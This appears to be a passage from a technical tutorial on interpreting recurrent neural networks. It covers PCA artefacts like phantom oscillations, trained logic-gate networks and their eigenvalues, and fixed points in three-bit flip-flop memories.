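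Low-dimensional activity and low-rank weights are different properties, and neither implies the other. A low-rank network has a recurrent weight matrix built from a few pairs of vectors. With a single pair, W = abᵀ, the recurrent input points along a, whatever the hidden state. A network of fifty units, each connected only to itself with a weight of 0.5, has a full-rank weight matrix, but its hidden state moves along a single line when driven by one weak input channel.

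Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, demonstrate the opposite case. They begin with a linear network,

dz/dt = −z + Wz + x

where W is −10uuᵀ plus a weaker random matrix and u is a vector of length 1. A constant input x leads to the steady response (I − W)⁻¹x. Along u, the recurrent feedback opposes the input ten times over, so the response is about one eleventh of the input. In other directions the feedback is weak. In their simulation, an input in a random direction produced a response more than 11 times larger than an equally strong input along u.

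They then gave every unit its own smoothly varying random input. The variance of the activity was spread over the components about as widely as that of the input, except on the last component, which lay within 8 degrees of u. The variance along u was 132 times smaller than along a random direction, so keeping only the leading components would have discarded the one direction that dominates the weights.

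This result requires high-dimensional input, strong low-rank weights and a stable resting state. The two vectors of each pair must also overlap, either with each other or with those of another pair. If a and b are independent random vectors, they are nearly orthogonal and the activity becomes low-dimensional. Small tasks usually have only a few input channels, so they can produce low-dimensional activity whatever the rank of the weights. Wan and Rosenbaum's analysis linearizes around one stable state, so it does not apply to a network as it moves between several attractors or around a limit cycle.

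### False crossings and merged states

While the input is constant, the present hidden state determines the next one, so two trajectories cannot pass through the same state and then separate. In a projection they can appear to. Consider a closed trajectory with the coordinates

(sin θ, sin 2θ, 0.3 cos θ)

as θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees. Two components account for 96% of its variance and draw a figure of eight that crosses itself at the centre. Someone reading the plot might wonder how the network "knows" which branch to take. At the apparent crossing, though, the missing coordinate is 0.3 on one pass and −0.3 on the other, so the two states are 0.6 apart and nothing has to choose between branches.

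Trajectories can cross in a plot for reasons other than projection. Under different inputs, they can pass through the same state and then separate. In a network that updates in discrete steps, the plotted lines between successive states can also cross even if no two states coincide.

Merged states, such as the eight attractors that appeared as four points, arise in the same way. More generally, PCA uses only means and covariances, which very different datasets can share. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate this with a single cloud of points, several separate clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur, all with the same principal components. Researchers can easily address this problem in a trained network because they have the complete hidden state and can measure distances there instead of on the plot.

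### Oscillations that are not there

PCA can also produce oscillating scores from activity that does not oscillate, as Shinn described in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In a commentary on Shinn's article, Dyer and Kording explain that oscillating components arise when signals change smoothly or are shifted copies of one another.

Seven units are enough for an example. They all start at 0, and at each step one more of them switches to 1 and stays there. The run has eight states, and no unit ever switches back. The scores on the first component are

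1.26, 1.07, 0.71, 0.25, −0.25, −0.71, −1.07, −1.26

and those on the second are

0.60, 0.25, −0.25, −0.60, −0.60, −0.25, 0.25, 0.60

Both lists are samples of a cosine, with the first covering half a cycle and the second a full cycle. The next component covers a cycle and a half. The three components account for 63%, 16% and 8% of the variance, respectively.

The second component weights the units, in the order they switch on, by −0.35, −0.50, −0.35, 0, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.35. Its score therefore falls as the early units switch on and rises as the late ones do. Some reversal like this is unavoidable in PCA. The first component already follows the overall progress of the run, and scores on different components must be uncorrelated, so the second score cannot also move steadily in one direction. It reverses once, and each later component's score reverses one more time than the previous one's.

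The sinusoids have a more general cause. The scores are eigenvectors of XXᵀ, the matrix that compares every time step with every other. If the activity is smooth and behaves similarly throughout the run, each entry depends mainly on the time between the two steps, so the matrix is nearly constant along its diagonals. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes it as more or less "Toeplitz", the mathematical term for this property. Multiplying a signal by such a matrix mixes each value with its neighbours in the same proportions everywhere. Away from the ends of the run, this changes a sinusoid's size but not its frequency, so sinusoids are approximate eigenvectors. Mixing neighbours weakens slow sinusoids least, so they have the largest eigenvalues and appear as the first components. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice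 systems*, derives a similar link between principal components and Fourier analysis for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every position.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the case of pure drift. They were studying plots of a network's weights during training, but their mathematics applies to any random walk, in which each state is the previous one plus an independent random step. For a long walk of n steps in a space of many more dimensions, the score on component k at step t is proportional to

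cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is

6/(π²k²)

The first three shares are 61%, 15% and 7%. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely. One common measure of dimensionality, the square of the summed eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, is only 2.5 for the walk, although it moves in a new direction at every step.

Plotting this walk's second principal component against its third gives a curve that crosses itself once, at steps 167 and 833, and encloses a loop. Those two states are separated by 666 independent random steps, so in a high-dimensional space they are about √666, or 26, step lengths apart.

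Noisy activity around a stable fixed point can look much like a random walk in these plots. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated walks in which each step shrinks the displacement from a central point by a fraction α before adding noise. Over 1,000 steps, the plots were almost identical to those of a pure random walk when α was 0.0001, began to differ at 0.001 and were unrecognisable at 0.1. In a trained network, 1 − α corresponds to an eigenvalue of the update's Jacobian, so noise is most likely to produce false cycles around the slow points of a memory network. The theorem assumes many more dimensions than steps, but a 50-unit network recorded for hundreds of steps has fewer. In a test with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 steps, the shapes persisted with some irregularity, but a network with only one or two slow directions may give quite different curves.

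PCA can produce sinusoids from data without any drift if the data are shifted copies of one pattern. Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 randomly shifted copies of a vector of random values, and their principal components were sines and cosines. A recurrent network would produce similar data if each unit gave the same brief burst of activity at a different moment. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a relative of PCA designed to find planes in which activity rotates, can also find rotations that do not exist.

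### Telling a real cycle from a false one

A quick first test for phantom oscillations is to compare the components' frequencies. In phantom oscillations, according to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component typically has its own frequency, and the slower ones explain more variance. The two-unit rotator has two components with equal variance and the same period, a quarter of a cycle apart. The test isn't decisive, because shifts that wrap around from the end to the beginning also produce matching pairs of sines and cosines.

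Surrogate data, made by shuffling the order of the recorded step-to-step changes and adding them up again, are more informative. Shuffling preserves the start, the end and the step sizes but destroys any regular cycle. If the same PCA produces equally clean loops from many surrogates, the original loop is not evidence of an oscillation. Shuffling also makes the path rougher, so a stricter comparison uses random curves as smooth as the network's activity.

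To check whether the oscillation depends on learning, one can compare the trained network with an untrained one that has the same architecture and inputs. *Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing* studies a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed random weights in which only the readout learns. At strongly negative values of a bias parameter, every principal component the study plots alternates with a period of two steps, an oscillation that training did not create.

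Running the network for longer with constant input distinguishes drift from a cycle more directly. The second component of a random walk always completes one cycle per run, so its apparent period is 500 steps in a 500-step run and 1,000 steps in a run twice as long. The rotator takes about twelve steps per turn in both runs.

The most direct check is to measure the distance between successive passes in the full hidden-state space. Each time the plotted trajectory returns to the same place, the researcher measures how far the complete hidden state is from the nearest point on the previous pass, interpolating between steps where necessary. This distance shrinks towards zero on a stable limit cycle, apart from noise, but stays large in a random walk, as with the 26 step lengths above.

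A cosine-shaped score can carry information even when the underlying process does not cycle. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, a post about random walks in interpretability research, notes that when a process develops in stages, the second component tends to turn at the midpoint of the development, even if that is far from the midpoint of the run.

### An agent with oscillating components and no identifiable timer

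Even a real oscillation may not be the mechanism a researcher is looking for. In *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a simplified cooking game. The agent put an onion in an oven, waited for the soup to cook and delivered it for a reward. Cooking took 7, 8, 9 or 10 steps, depending on the agent, and the input did not show when the soup was ready. Other agents also had to compare numbers during the first part of the wait. On average, they checked the oven later than the agents without this second task at all four durations, much as people tend to produce longer intervals when a second task distracts them.

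The agents' memory was a layer of 256 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which are recurrent units with gates that control what they store. Without this layer, an agent tried the oven at every step until the soup came out. Pednekar and colleagues applied PCA to 100 steps of LSTM activity and found complex oscillations that restarted after each delivery. They then measured the frequencies in the first component for cooking times of 7 and 10 steps. The agents without the number task had some peaks at or above the frequency of one cycle per cooking time, while the agents with it had peaks at lower frequencies. This difference fits the agents' behaviour, but Pednekar and colleagues could not link the peaks to a timing mechanism. Earlier work on an agent trained only to reproduce intervals had found counter-like activity in the principal components.

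Drift alone is unlikely to explain the oscillation, because it would give the first component half a cycle over the 100 steps instead of a restart at every delivery. The oscillation more likely comes from the game itself. The agent repeatedly fetches, waits and delivers, so its inputs repeat at roughly the rate at which it makes soup, and units that merely respond to those inputs would oscillate too. The frequency measurement is also too coarse to separate similar cooking times reliably, since 100 steps resolve frequencies about 0.01 cycles per step apart, and the frequencies for cooking times of 9 and 10 steps differ by only 0.011. A better test would keep the agent still beside a cooking oven, so that its input stays constant, and check whether the hidden state keeps changing in a way that predicts when the agent will next try the oven.

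## Logic gates on timed pulses: AND, OR and XOR

A single latch can act as a logic gate. The one-unit latch with a weight of 1.5 starts at rest at −0.859, and each pulse adds to the unit's summed input for one step. The unit's own feedback contributes 1.5 × −0.859, or about −1.29, so the next activity is positive only if the pulses add more than 1.29. If each of the two input channels has a weight of 0.9, the unit computes AND. One pulse raises the activity to −0.37, from which it falls back to −0.859. Two simultaneous pulses add 1.8 and raise it to 0.47, from which it climbs to 0.859 and stays there. If both weights are 1.5, one pulse is enough to switch the unit, so it computes OR.

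The threshold is lower for longer pulses because the latch accumulates input from step to step. A pulse of 20 steps flips it at about 0.24 per step, so weights of 0.15 would give AND and weights of 0.3 would give OR. Accumulation also makes the gate's timing imprecise. With one-step pulses and weights of 0.9, the AND latch still flips if the second pulse comes one or two steps after the first, but not three, even if both pulses arrive on the same channel.

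No choice of weights gives XOR. Each pulse alone would have to add more than 1.29, so the two together would add more than 2.58 and flip the unit as well. In the usual terminology, XOR is not linearly separable: no threshold on a weighted sum of the inputs puts the four cases on the correct sides. Two latches are enough, though. Give one the OR weights and the other the AND weights, and let the output be

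z = 0.58 (h_OR − h_AND)

Without a pulse, both units rest at −0.859 and the output is 0. One pulse flips only the OR unit, and the output is 1. Two pulses flip both units, and the output returns to 0. The output is therefore the same after no pulses and after two, but the hidden states differ.

### The trained networks

In *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne and Laje (2019, last revised 2023) trained their standard 50-unit networks on these gates. Each trial lasted 200 milliseconds, in 1-millisecond steps. Pulses lasted 20 milliseconds and came with Gaussian noise of up to 10% of the pulse height. The output had to respond 20 milliseconds later. Each network trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the training examples.

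In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) used nearly the same set-up for AND, OR, XOR and a set-reset flip-flop, with more than 20 networks for each task and initialization. Jarne then classified the networks one by one from their responses to noise-free pulses. The journal version, Jarne (2022), gives the same results.

Both studies compared two ways of choosing the initial recurrent weights. One draws them independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/N, which scatters the eigenvalues of W inside a circle of radius 1 in the complex plane. The other uses a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector, so all its eigenvalues lie exactly on that circle. Jarne and Laje trained 20 networks of each type per task and counted how many learned it:

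| Task | Orthogonal start | Random normal start |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 85% | 65% |
| OR | 90% | 80% |
| XOR | 90% | 55% |
| NOT | 90% | 45% |
| Set-reset flip-flop | 95% | 65% |

The improvement, which Jarne and Laje call slight, varies considerably between tasks. For AND, the percentages correspond to 17 networks against 13, a difference that chance would often produce (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.27). For XOR, they correspond to 18 against 11 (p ≈ 0.03). The orthogonal start also did better on every task in the table, which makes a real advantage likely.

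Jarne and Laje suggest that training has to push a few eigenvalues out of the circle and that this is easier when they start on its edge. It may also help that an orthogonal matrix neither shrinks nor enlarges the error signal that backpropagation sends back through time, at least while activity is small. Their results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The networks that failed were those that hadn't learned the task within 20 epochs, so some might have learned it with more training.

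Jarne and Laje found that networks learned the NOT task, in which the output must go high if no pulse arrives, only with a bias, a constant added to each unit's summed input. The networks for the other tasks had no bias. Without a bias or an input, a tanh network that starts with zero activity stays at zero, because tanh(0) = 0, and so its output stays at zero too.

Starting from zero also explains why the trained AND, OR and XOR networks responded correctly whenever the pulse came, even though the training pulses always came at the same moment. The hidden state does not move until the pulse arrives, so an early and a late pulse act on the same starting state. In a NOT network the hidden state begins to move immediately, and Jarne and Laje found that this network did not generalize to other pulse times.

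### Two AND networks with different final states

Jarne and Laje describe two of their AND networks in detail. In network ID14, activity ended at a fixed point in all four cases. With no pulse, every unit stayed at zero. After two pulses, the hidden state moved to a non-zero fixed point where the readout was high. After a single pulse, it moved to one of two other non-zero fixed points, depending on which channel had carried the pulse, and the readout was low. The network therefore kept a record of the channel, although the task does not require it.

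Network ID04 gave the same outputs, and its activity again settled at fixed points with no pulse or two pulses. After a single pulse, however, its units oscillated for the rest of the trial while the output stayed at zero. One passage of the paper assigns the no-pulse case to the high output state, but this must be an error because AND requires a low output there.

Jarne found the same variety across the AND and XOR networks. When the correct output was low, the units oscillated, settled at constant non-zero values or decayed to zero after the pulses. A high output could come from oscillation or constant non-zero activity, but not from decay, because the output is a weighted sum of the units' activity and would also fall to zero. In XOR network 10, for example, a single pulse led to a fixed point with a high output, and two pulses led to an oscillation with a low one. Jarne and Laje also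 found several kinds of solution in networks of 500 units, so the variety is not limited to very small networks.

Jarne and Laje call all four final states of ID14 stable fixed points, but they also show that training left its weight matrix with a real eigenvalue above 1, which makes the zero state unstable by the stability rule for networks that update in steps. The zero state appears stable in the plots because the test pulses had no noise and activity started at exactly zero. An eigenvalue of 1.05, for example, would multiply a small disturbance by about 17,000 in 200 steps if saturation did not stop the growth. Jarne and Laje report that noise only made the trajectories of the decision tasks less clear, so the growth from rest may be slow, or the noise may hardly excite the unstable direction. They did not measure the growth rate or how strongly noise excites that direction.

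It is also unclear whether ID04 has two different limit cycles for the two single-pulse cases, as Jarne and Laje state. They fitted the principal components separately for each combination of inputs, so the same loop could look different in each case. Measuring the distance between the loops in the full 50-dimensional space would show whether they differ.

### Why a trained gate is more than a threshold

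The trained AND networks do not seem to work like the AND latch. Jarne and Laje report that the networks still performed the task with pulses at 55% and at 600% of their normal height. The latch with weights of 0.9 works only between about 72% and 143%. Below that range two pulses are too weak to flip it, and above it one pulse is enough. At 600%, a single pulse is three times as strong as two normal pulses together, so a threshold on the total input could not keep the output low, as the task requires.

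A network with many units can instead respond to the direction in which input pulses move its hidden state. Each input channel has its own 50 weights, so a pulse on one channel moves the state in a different direction from a pulse on the other, and two pulses together move it in a third. Making the pulses taller changes how far the state moves much more than it changes the direction, at least until the units saturate.

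Suppose that in ID04 the two channels push the hidden state the same way along the direction that leads to the high fixed point, but opposite ways within the plane of the oscillation. Two simultaneous pulses would then cancel in that plane and add up along the other direction, so the network would go to the fixed point. A single pulse would push the state both along that direction and within the plane, and the network may then oscillate instead. Jarne and Laje did not test this arrangement, but it would be easy to check by comparing each channel's input weights with the leading eigenvectors of W.

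### How an oscillation gives a steady zero

An output that stays at zero while the units oscillate may look surprising, but the readout needs to satisfy only a few conditions. If the oscillation is nearly sinusoidal, the hidden state follows

h(t) = u cos ωt + v sin ωt

where u and v are fixed lists of 50 numbers. The output is

z(t) = (W_out u) cos ωt + (W_out v) sin ωt

The output is zero at every moment if W_out u and W_out v are both zero. These two conditions on 50 readout weights leave plenty of freedom to produce a high output at some other fixed point.

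Three units that oscillate a third of a cycle apart, for example, cancel when the readout weights them equally, because whenever one is at 1 the other two are at −0.5. But if the oscillation is large, tanh flattens its peaks, which adds a weaker component at three times the frequency. A third of the original cycle is one full cycle of this component, so it rises and falls together in all three units, and equal weights add it up. The output then keeps a small ripple unless the readout meets further conditions.

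Jarne found that an oscillation usually went with the low output and a constant level with the high one, with the reverse in fewer than 20% of cases. A probable reason is the symmetry of these networks. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x) and there is no bias, reversing the sign of the hidden state and all inputs reverses the sign of all later states and outputs. A limit cycle that grows out of the zero state is its own mirror image under this reversal, so each unit's activity averages to zero over a cycle. Any weighted sum of the units also averages to zero, so such a cycle can support a steady output of 0 but not 1. To hold a high output while oscillating, a network would need an off-centre cycle, which is more elaborate.

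When Jarne and Laje removed one randomly chosen unit from their logic-gate networks, the networks failed for every combination of inputs, so no group of units had specialized in a particular combination. They then deleted connections from ten AND networks, starting with the weakest. The output had deteriorated by the time 14% of the connections were gone, and at 20% the networks no longer worked. Deleting only positive or only negative connections also broke them.

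The weakest fifth of normally distributed weights contributes only about 0.4% of the sum of their squares. The trained weights should be close to normally distributed, since Jarne found that training changed their standard deviation by less than 0.5%. So a very small change to the matrix stopped the networks from working. The damage may have disrupted the delicate cancellation in the readout, or it may have destroyed the final states. Retraining only the readout after the damage would distinguish these two possibilities. If performance recovered, the hidden states would still contain the answer.

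### A second pulse and the set-reset flip-flop

Jarne also tested the gates with a second pulse, which they had not been trained to handle. In AND network 15, a single pulse had led to an oscillation with a low output. From there, two simultaneous pulses moved the network to the high state, as they would have from rest, while another single pulse disturbed the oscillation briefly before the output returned to zero. Once the output was high, a second pair of pulses left it high, but a single pulse returned the network to the low state. Other AND networks responded differently to a single pulse in the high state. Training had never scored this case, so it did not push the networks toward the same response.

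Negative pulses did not undo positive ones. From a low output, two simultaneous negative pulses drove the output to a negative level, and one negative pulse left it at zero. From a high output, the result varied between networks. The results for a network at rest follow from the symmetry described above. If two positive pulses lead to an output of 1, two negative ones must lead to −1, and if one positive pulse leaves the output at 0, one negative pulse must do the same. Every attractor with a high output has a mirror image with a negative output, although the AND task does not require it.

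The set-reset flip-flop task requires some of this untrained behaviour, because a repeated pulse on the same channel must change nothing. Jarne and Laje trained the flip-flop networks on 400-millisecond trials, with pulses at random intervals and never on both channels at once. Jarne compares the trained flip-flops to AND network 15, which stayed in its low state after a second single pulse.

In flip-flop network ID06, the high output was a stable fixed point and the low output a limit cycle. A set pulse stopped the oscillation and a reset pulse started it again. Jarne and Laje note that a reset did not return the network to its initial state, although the output alone does not show the difference. Before the first pulse the output was zero because all units were silent, and after a reset it was zero because their oscillations cancelled. Other flip-flop networks held the low output at a fixed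 point instead, and Jarne found that their behaviour varied greatly.

### Several gates in one network

A network can also learn several of these tasks at once if an extra input, the context signal, selects which one to perform. Jarne (2021), in *Multitasking in RNN*, trained such networks and again found different solutions for the same set of tasks. In an earlier conference abstract, *Studying neural mechanisms in recurrent neural network trained for multitasking*, Jarne (2020) asked whether each task has its own module of units or the same units take part in several tasks.

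*The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* found that networks tend to share attractors between tasks. The attractors formed one after another during training, and the networks reused existing dynamics where possible.

A context signal may need to change a network's dynamics only slightly to switch its logic, as in the latch. With pulse weights of 0.9, the latch computes AND. A steady context input of 0.2 is too weak to flip it, but raises its resting activity from −0.859 to about −0.65. A single pulse then brings the activity above zero, so the unit computes OR. Both gates use one low attractor and one high one, and the context only moves them slightly and lowers the threshold between them.

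### What the eigenvalues of the weight matrix predict

Jarne's main claim is that the eigenvalues of W outside the unit circle indicate which states a network uses. A real eigenvalue above 1 should correspond to a fixed point, a complex pair to an oscillation, and a real eigenvalue below −1 to a very fast oscillation. In more than 70% of the AND and XOR networks, at least three eigenvalues lay outside the circle, usually one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. In about 10%, all the eigenvalues outside the circle were real, and the units settled at constant levels for both high and low outputs. Fewer than 10% had more than two complex pairs outside the circle, which made their oscillations more complicated. Jarne reports being able to match the positions of the eigenvalues with the approximate behaviour of the units in every network.

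Counting the eigenvalues of W is quick and requires no simulation or search for fixed points. But W equals the Jacobian only at zero activity and without a bias, so its eigenvalues describe how activity leaves the rest state but don't determine where it ends up.

The two-unit rotator makes the difference concrete. Suppose that each step turns the state by 10 degrees and doubles its distance from the origin, before tanh limits it:

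h → tanh(2 R h)

where R is the rotation by 10 degrees. The eigenvalues of the weight matrix are a complex pair of modulus 2, so by Jarne's reading the network should oscillate, with a period of 36 steps. Starting from (0.1, 0), activity does begin to turn. Within about ten steps, however, it comes to rest near (0.89, 0.98) and stays there. At that point the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are real, about 0.42 and 0.09, so the final state is a stable fixed point with no rotation around it. The rotator with a growth factor of 1.2 and a rotation of 30 degrees goes on turning, although its eigenvalues are also a complex pair outside the circle.

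A network can even have a second attractor when every eigenvalue of W lies inside the circle. Jarne states that a network needs at least one eigenvalue with a real part above 1 to perform OR. Consider two units with

W = [[1.5, −0.15], [5, 0]]

where both channels feed the first unit with a weight of 1. The eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.43i, with a modulus of 0.87, so the rest state is stable. Nevertheless, a one-step pulse on either channel, or on both, sends the network to a second stable state at about (0.75, 1.00). Reading the first unit with a weight of 1.33 gives an output of 1 there and 0 at rest, which is OR.

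The network works because the second unit inhibits the first. Near zero, this inhibition grows in proportion to activity and keeps the network quiet. Once the second unit saturates, the inhibition can't exceed 0.15, and the first unit's excitation of itself outweighs it. The task therefore doesn't require Jarne's condition, though networks trained in a particular way regularly meet it.

The same applies to the number of states. Jarne argues that AND and XOR need at least three modes (rest, a high state and a separate low state that follows a pulse), while OR needs only two. The AND latch needs only two attractors, because a single pulse dies away and the unit returns to rest. Jarne also observed activity sometimes decaying to zero, which is the same solution, at least within the trial window. For network ID14, Jarne and Laje show a single eigenvalue outside the unit circle but describe three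 different non-zero fixed points. A single real eigenvalue that has just passed 1 creates only one pair, a state and its mirror image, so any others must depend on saturation further from rest.

In the OR networks, the eigenvalues also depended on the initial weights. Most networks that started with orthogonal weights had three eigenvalues outside the unit circle, while most that started with random normal weights had one. When a network had more than the task required, the pulses generally activated the fixed point associated with the real eigenvalue rather than the oscillation. Jarne concludes that a network may have additional modes that no input activates. This is reasonable, but it weakens the prediction, because someone who sees a complex pair must still run the network to find out whether it oscillates in any of the four cases.

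Even so, the match that Jarne found is probably not a coincidence. The eigenvalues started on or inside the circle and training changed the weights very little, so the outlying eigenvalues may be only slightly outside it. If so, activity grows slowly from rest and may level off while the units are still far from saturation, where the Jacobian still resembles W. The rotator with a growth factor of 1.01 behaves this way, settling into a small oscillation at nearly the predicted frequency. The prediction should therefore become less reliable as the eigenvalues move outwards and activity grows. A direct test would be to find the final states with a fixed-point search and compare the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each one with those of W. Neither study reports this comparison.

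Jarne also examines how activity moves from rest to its final state, and attributes the transient to the non-normality of W. A known condition for transient growth in the continuous-time equation is that the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2, has an eigenvalue above 1. All the networks met this condition, but the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is always at least as large as the largest real part among the eigenvalues of W. Any network with a real eigenvalue above 1 therefore meets the condition, and meeting it adds no evidence that non-normality matters.

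### Frequencies and the time step

For networks that oscillate, Jarne estimates the frequency from the leading complex eigenvalue λ as

f = Im(λ) / (2π Re(λ))

This frequency formula applies when time is continuous, not when it advances in steps. In continuous time, a mode grows at the rate Re(λ) − 1, where the 1 comes from the leak. If saturation weakens all the recurrent feedback by a common factor s, growth stops when s Re(λ) = 1. The mode then rotates at s Im(λ), or Im(λ)/Re(λ), radians per unit of time, and dividing by 2π gives the formula.

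The trained networks, however, update in steps of 1 millisecond and have no leak. Jarne (2024), in *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond*, uses the same update for a three-bit memory. Each step multiplies the mode by λ, so growth stops when s|λ| = 1. Weakening the feedback does not change the angle of λ, and the network turns by that angle at every step. To the same approximation, its frequency is the angle divided by 2π. The two estimates compare as follows for steps of 1 millisecond:

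| Angle of the eigenvalue | Frequency from the angle | Frequency from the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8° | 30 Hz | 30.4 Hz |
| 30° | 83 Hz | 92 Hz |
| 60° | 167 Hz | 276 Hz |
| 80° | 222 Hz | 903 Hz |

At 30 hertz, the frequency of the pulse-triggered oscillation task, the difference is too small to notice, which may be why the formula seemed to fit. When the angle of λ is 80 degrees, the formula predicts a frequency above 500 hertz, the maximum for a network that updates a thousand times a second. Above 90 degrees, Re(λ) is negative, so the predicted frequency is also negative.

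The very fast oscillations that Jarne observed in networks with a negative real eigenvalue also depend on the time step. Take a single unit with a recurrent weight of −1.2. In steps, it follows

h → tanh(−1.2h)

Each update reverses the sign of the activity and, near zero, increases its size by a fifth. The activity soon alternates between about 0.66 and −0.66, with a period of two steps, or 500 hertz. In continuous time, the same weight gives dh/dt = −h + tanh(−1.2h). Near zero the right-hand side is about −2.2h, so the activity decays to zero without changing sign. Simulating the continuous equation with a step of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1 also produces this decay, since each step multiplies a small activity by 1 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 0.78. The oscillation is part of how the trained network works, because the network is defined by the 1-millisecond update. But it would disappear in a circuit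 of neurons that obeyed the continuous equation, so it gives no reason to predict a fast rhythm in the cortex.

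## Flip-flop memory

A logic gate responds once to its inputs, whereas a flip-flop must be able to change its output when new inputs arrive. Researchers most often study the three-bit version. Each of its three input channels carries brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times, and each of its three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on the corresponding channel. The network therefore needs eight memory states, one for each combination of signs.

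### Twenty-seven fixed points from three latches

Three unconnected copies of the one-unit latch, each with a recurrent weight of 1.5, are enough to solve the three-channel flip-flop task. Each input channel drives only its own unit, with a weight of 2, and the readout multiplies each unit's activity by 1.16 to turn ±0.859 into ±1.

Each unit can be at −0.859, 0 or 0.859, so the network has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points, arranged on a cube. As with two latches, each unit at zero adds an unstable direction.

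| Units at zero | Fixed points | Place on the cube | Unstable directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Corners | 0 |
| One | 12 | Middles of the edges | 1 |
| Two | 6 | Centres of the faces | 2 |
| Three | 1 | Centre of the cube | 3 |

Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018) state in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* that k units in this kind of design can have up to 3^k fixed points, of which 2^k are stable.

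Each corner of the cube is a memory. A single pulse changes at most one bit, so any transition it causes follows one edge of the cube, past the saddle near the middle of that edge. Each of the 12 edges is used for two transitions, one in each direction, giving 24 in total. These transitions do not involve the face centres or the centre of the cube.

### What training produced

Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network on this task with FORCE learning. They drove it through all the transitions between memories, then searched for fixed points starting from 600 of the recorded states. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions each.

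The trained network has the same basic arrangement as the three latches, with memories at the corners of a rough cube and saddles with one unstable direction between them, although nobody designed it that way. This arrangement does not depend on FORCE learning. Jarne (2021), in *What you need to know to train recurrent neural networks*, a tutorial with open code, trained 400-unit networks on the task by backpropagation through time. Their memories also formed a cube-like shape, and in every network a small group of eigenvalues of the weight matrix had moved outside the unit circle while the rest stayed on it.

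The cube had a different orientation in each of the four networks that Jarne plotted, but this alone does not show that the networks differ. If the three bits vary equally, the activity has the same variance in every direction through the cube, so the principal component axes can lie at almost any angle.

### One transition, step by step

Suppose that the three latches store (−1, −1, −1) and a one-step pulse of +1 arrives on the first channel.

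The pulse adds 2 to the first unit's summed input, more than the 1.29 needed to flip it, and the unit's activity jumps from −0.859 to 0.61. The other two units do not change. After the pulse ends, the state is in a different basin of attraction, so the first unit's activity climbs to 0.859 without further input, and the network reaches (1, −1, −1).

The border between the two basins is the part of the plane h₁ = 0 where the other two units are negative. Every state on this border converges to the saddle at (0, −0.859, −0.859), so the saddle's two stable directions span the border. Its one unstable direction crosses the border and leads to one memory on each side.

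To check that their network switches in this way, Sussillo and Barak repeated the same transition while raising the pulse height from 0 to 1 in small steps. After weak pulses, the state returned to the old memory. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle the search had already found, and above a certain pulse height the state moved to the new memory.

This threshold is sharp in the latches. With an input weight of 2, the critical pulse height is about 0.644. A pulse of 0.64 leaves the first unit's activity at −0.008, and it takes 11 steps to fall back past −0.5. A pulse of 0.65 leaves it at 0.012, and it takes 10 steps to rise past 0.5. A full pulse takes it past 0.5 immediately, far from the saddle. The saddle therefore marks the border that a pulse has to push the state across, but it does not steer ordinary transitions by drawing the state towards it.

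If a pulse of height 0 leaves the memory alone and a pulse of height 1 flips it, some height in between must put the state exactly on the border between the two outcomes, and it then stays on that border as it evolves. The sweep shows that such a state approaches the saddle that the search had found, though it could have approached an unstable cycle or a fixed point that the search had missed. Sussillo and Barak describe this experiment for one of the 24 transitions.

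A plot of the leading principal components can hide the crossing. Sussillo and Barak had to use the input direction as one of the axes, because the pulses push the state along directions that the first three components leave out. Ceni and colleagues found the same in a 500-unit network trained on two bits. All its fixed points lay in a plane, and the state was near that plane most of the time, but each pulse drove the state out of the plane, and the switching took place in a three-dimensional space around each memory.

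### Fixed points with no apparent use

Sussillo and Barak started trajectories just off the two fixed points with four unstable directions. The trajectories connected three memories with one another, and Sussillo and Barak saw no purpose in these connections. They also found more than one saddle between some pairs of memories. If each of the cube's 12 edges has at least one saddle, four of the 16 saddles are extra.

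A simple mechanism can produce spare saddles. Ceni and colleagues built a latch from two units instead of one so that they could move the saddles closer to the memories and make the bit easier to flip. This latch has two attractors, two saddles and one repeller. Two copies store two bits and have 5 × 5, or 25, fixed points, but the task uses only the four attractors and eight one-direction saddles. Three copies would have 125 fixed points, with two one-direction saddles on each edge of the cube. The number of fixed points therefore depends on both how many bits the network stores and how it stores each one.

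The count of 26 is also incomplete, because the total number of fixed points must be odd. Sussillo and Barak's equations for this network contain no bias, so the zero state is a fixed point and all other fixed points come in pairs with opposite signs.

The Poincaré–Hopf theorem implies that Sussillo and Barak's list is missing at least seven fixed points. In a continuous-time tanh network, the recurrent input is bounded, so the leak pulls any very large activity inwards. If no fixed point has an eigenvalue of zero, those with an even number of unstable directions must then outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The three latches have 14 fixed points with an even number and 13 with an odd number. Sussillo and Barak list 10 even and 16 odd, so their network must have at least seven more even ones. These could be the six face centres and the zero state, but other combinations are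 possible. The search may have missed the face centres because it started from states visited during one-bit transitions, which would rarely come near them. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), discussed in a later section, reports 3-bit networks with saddles of one, two and three unstable dimensions.

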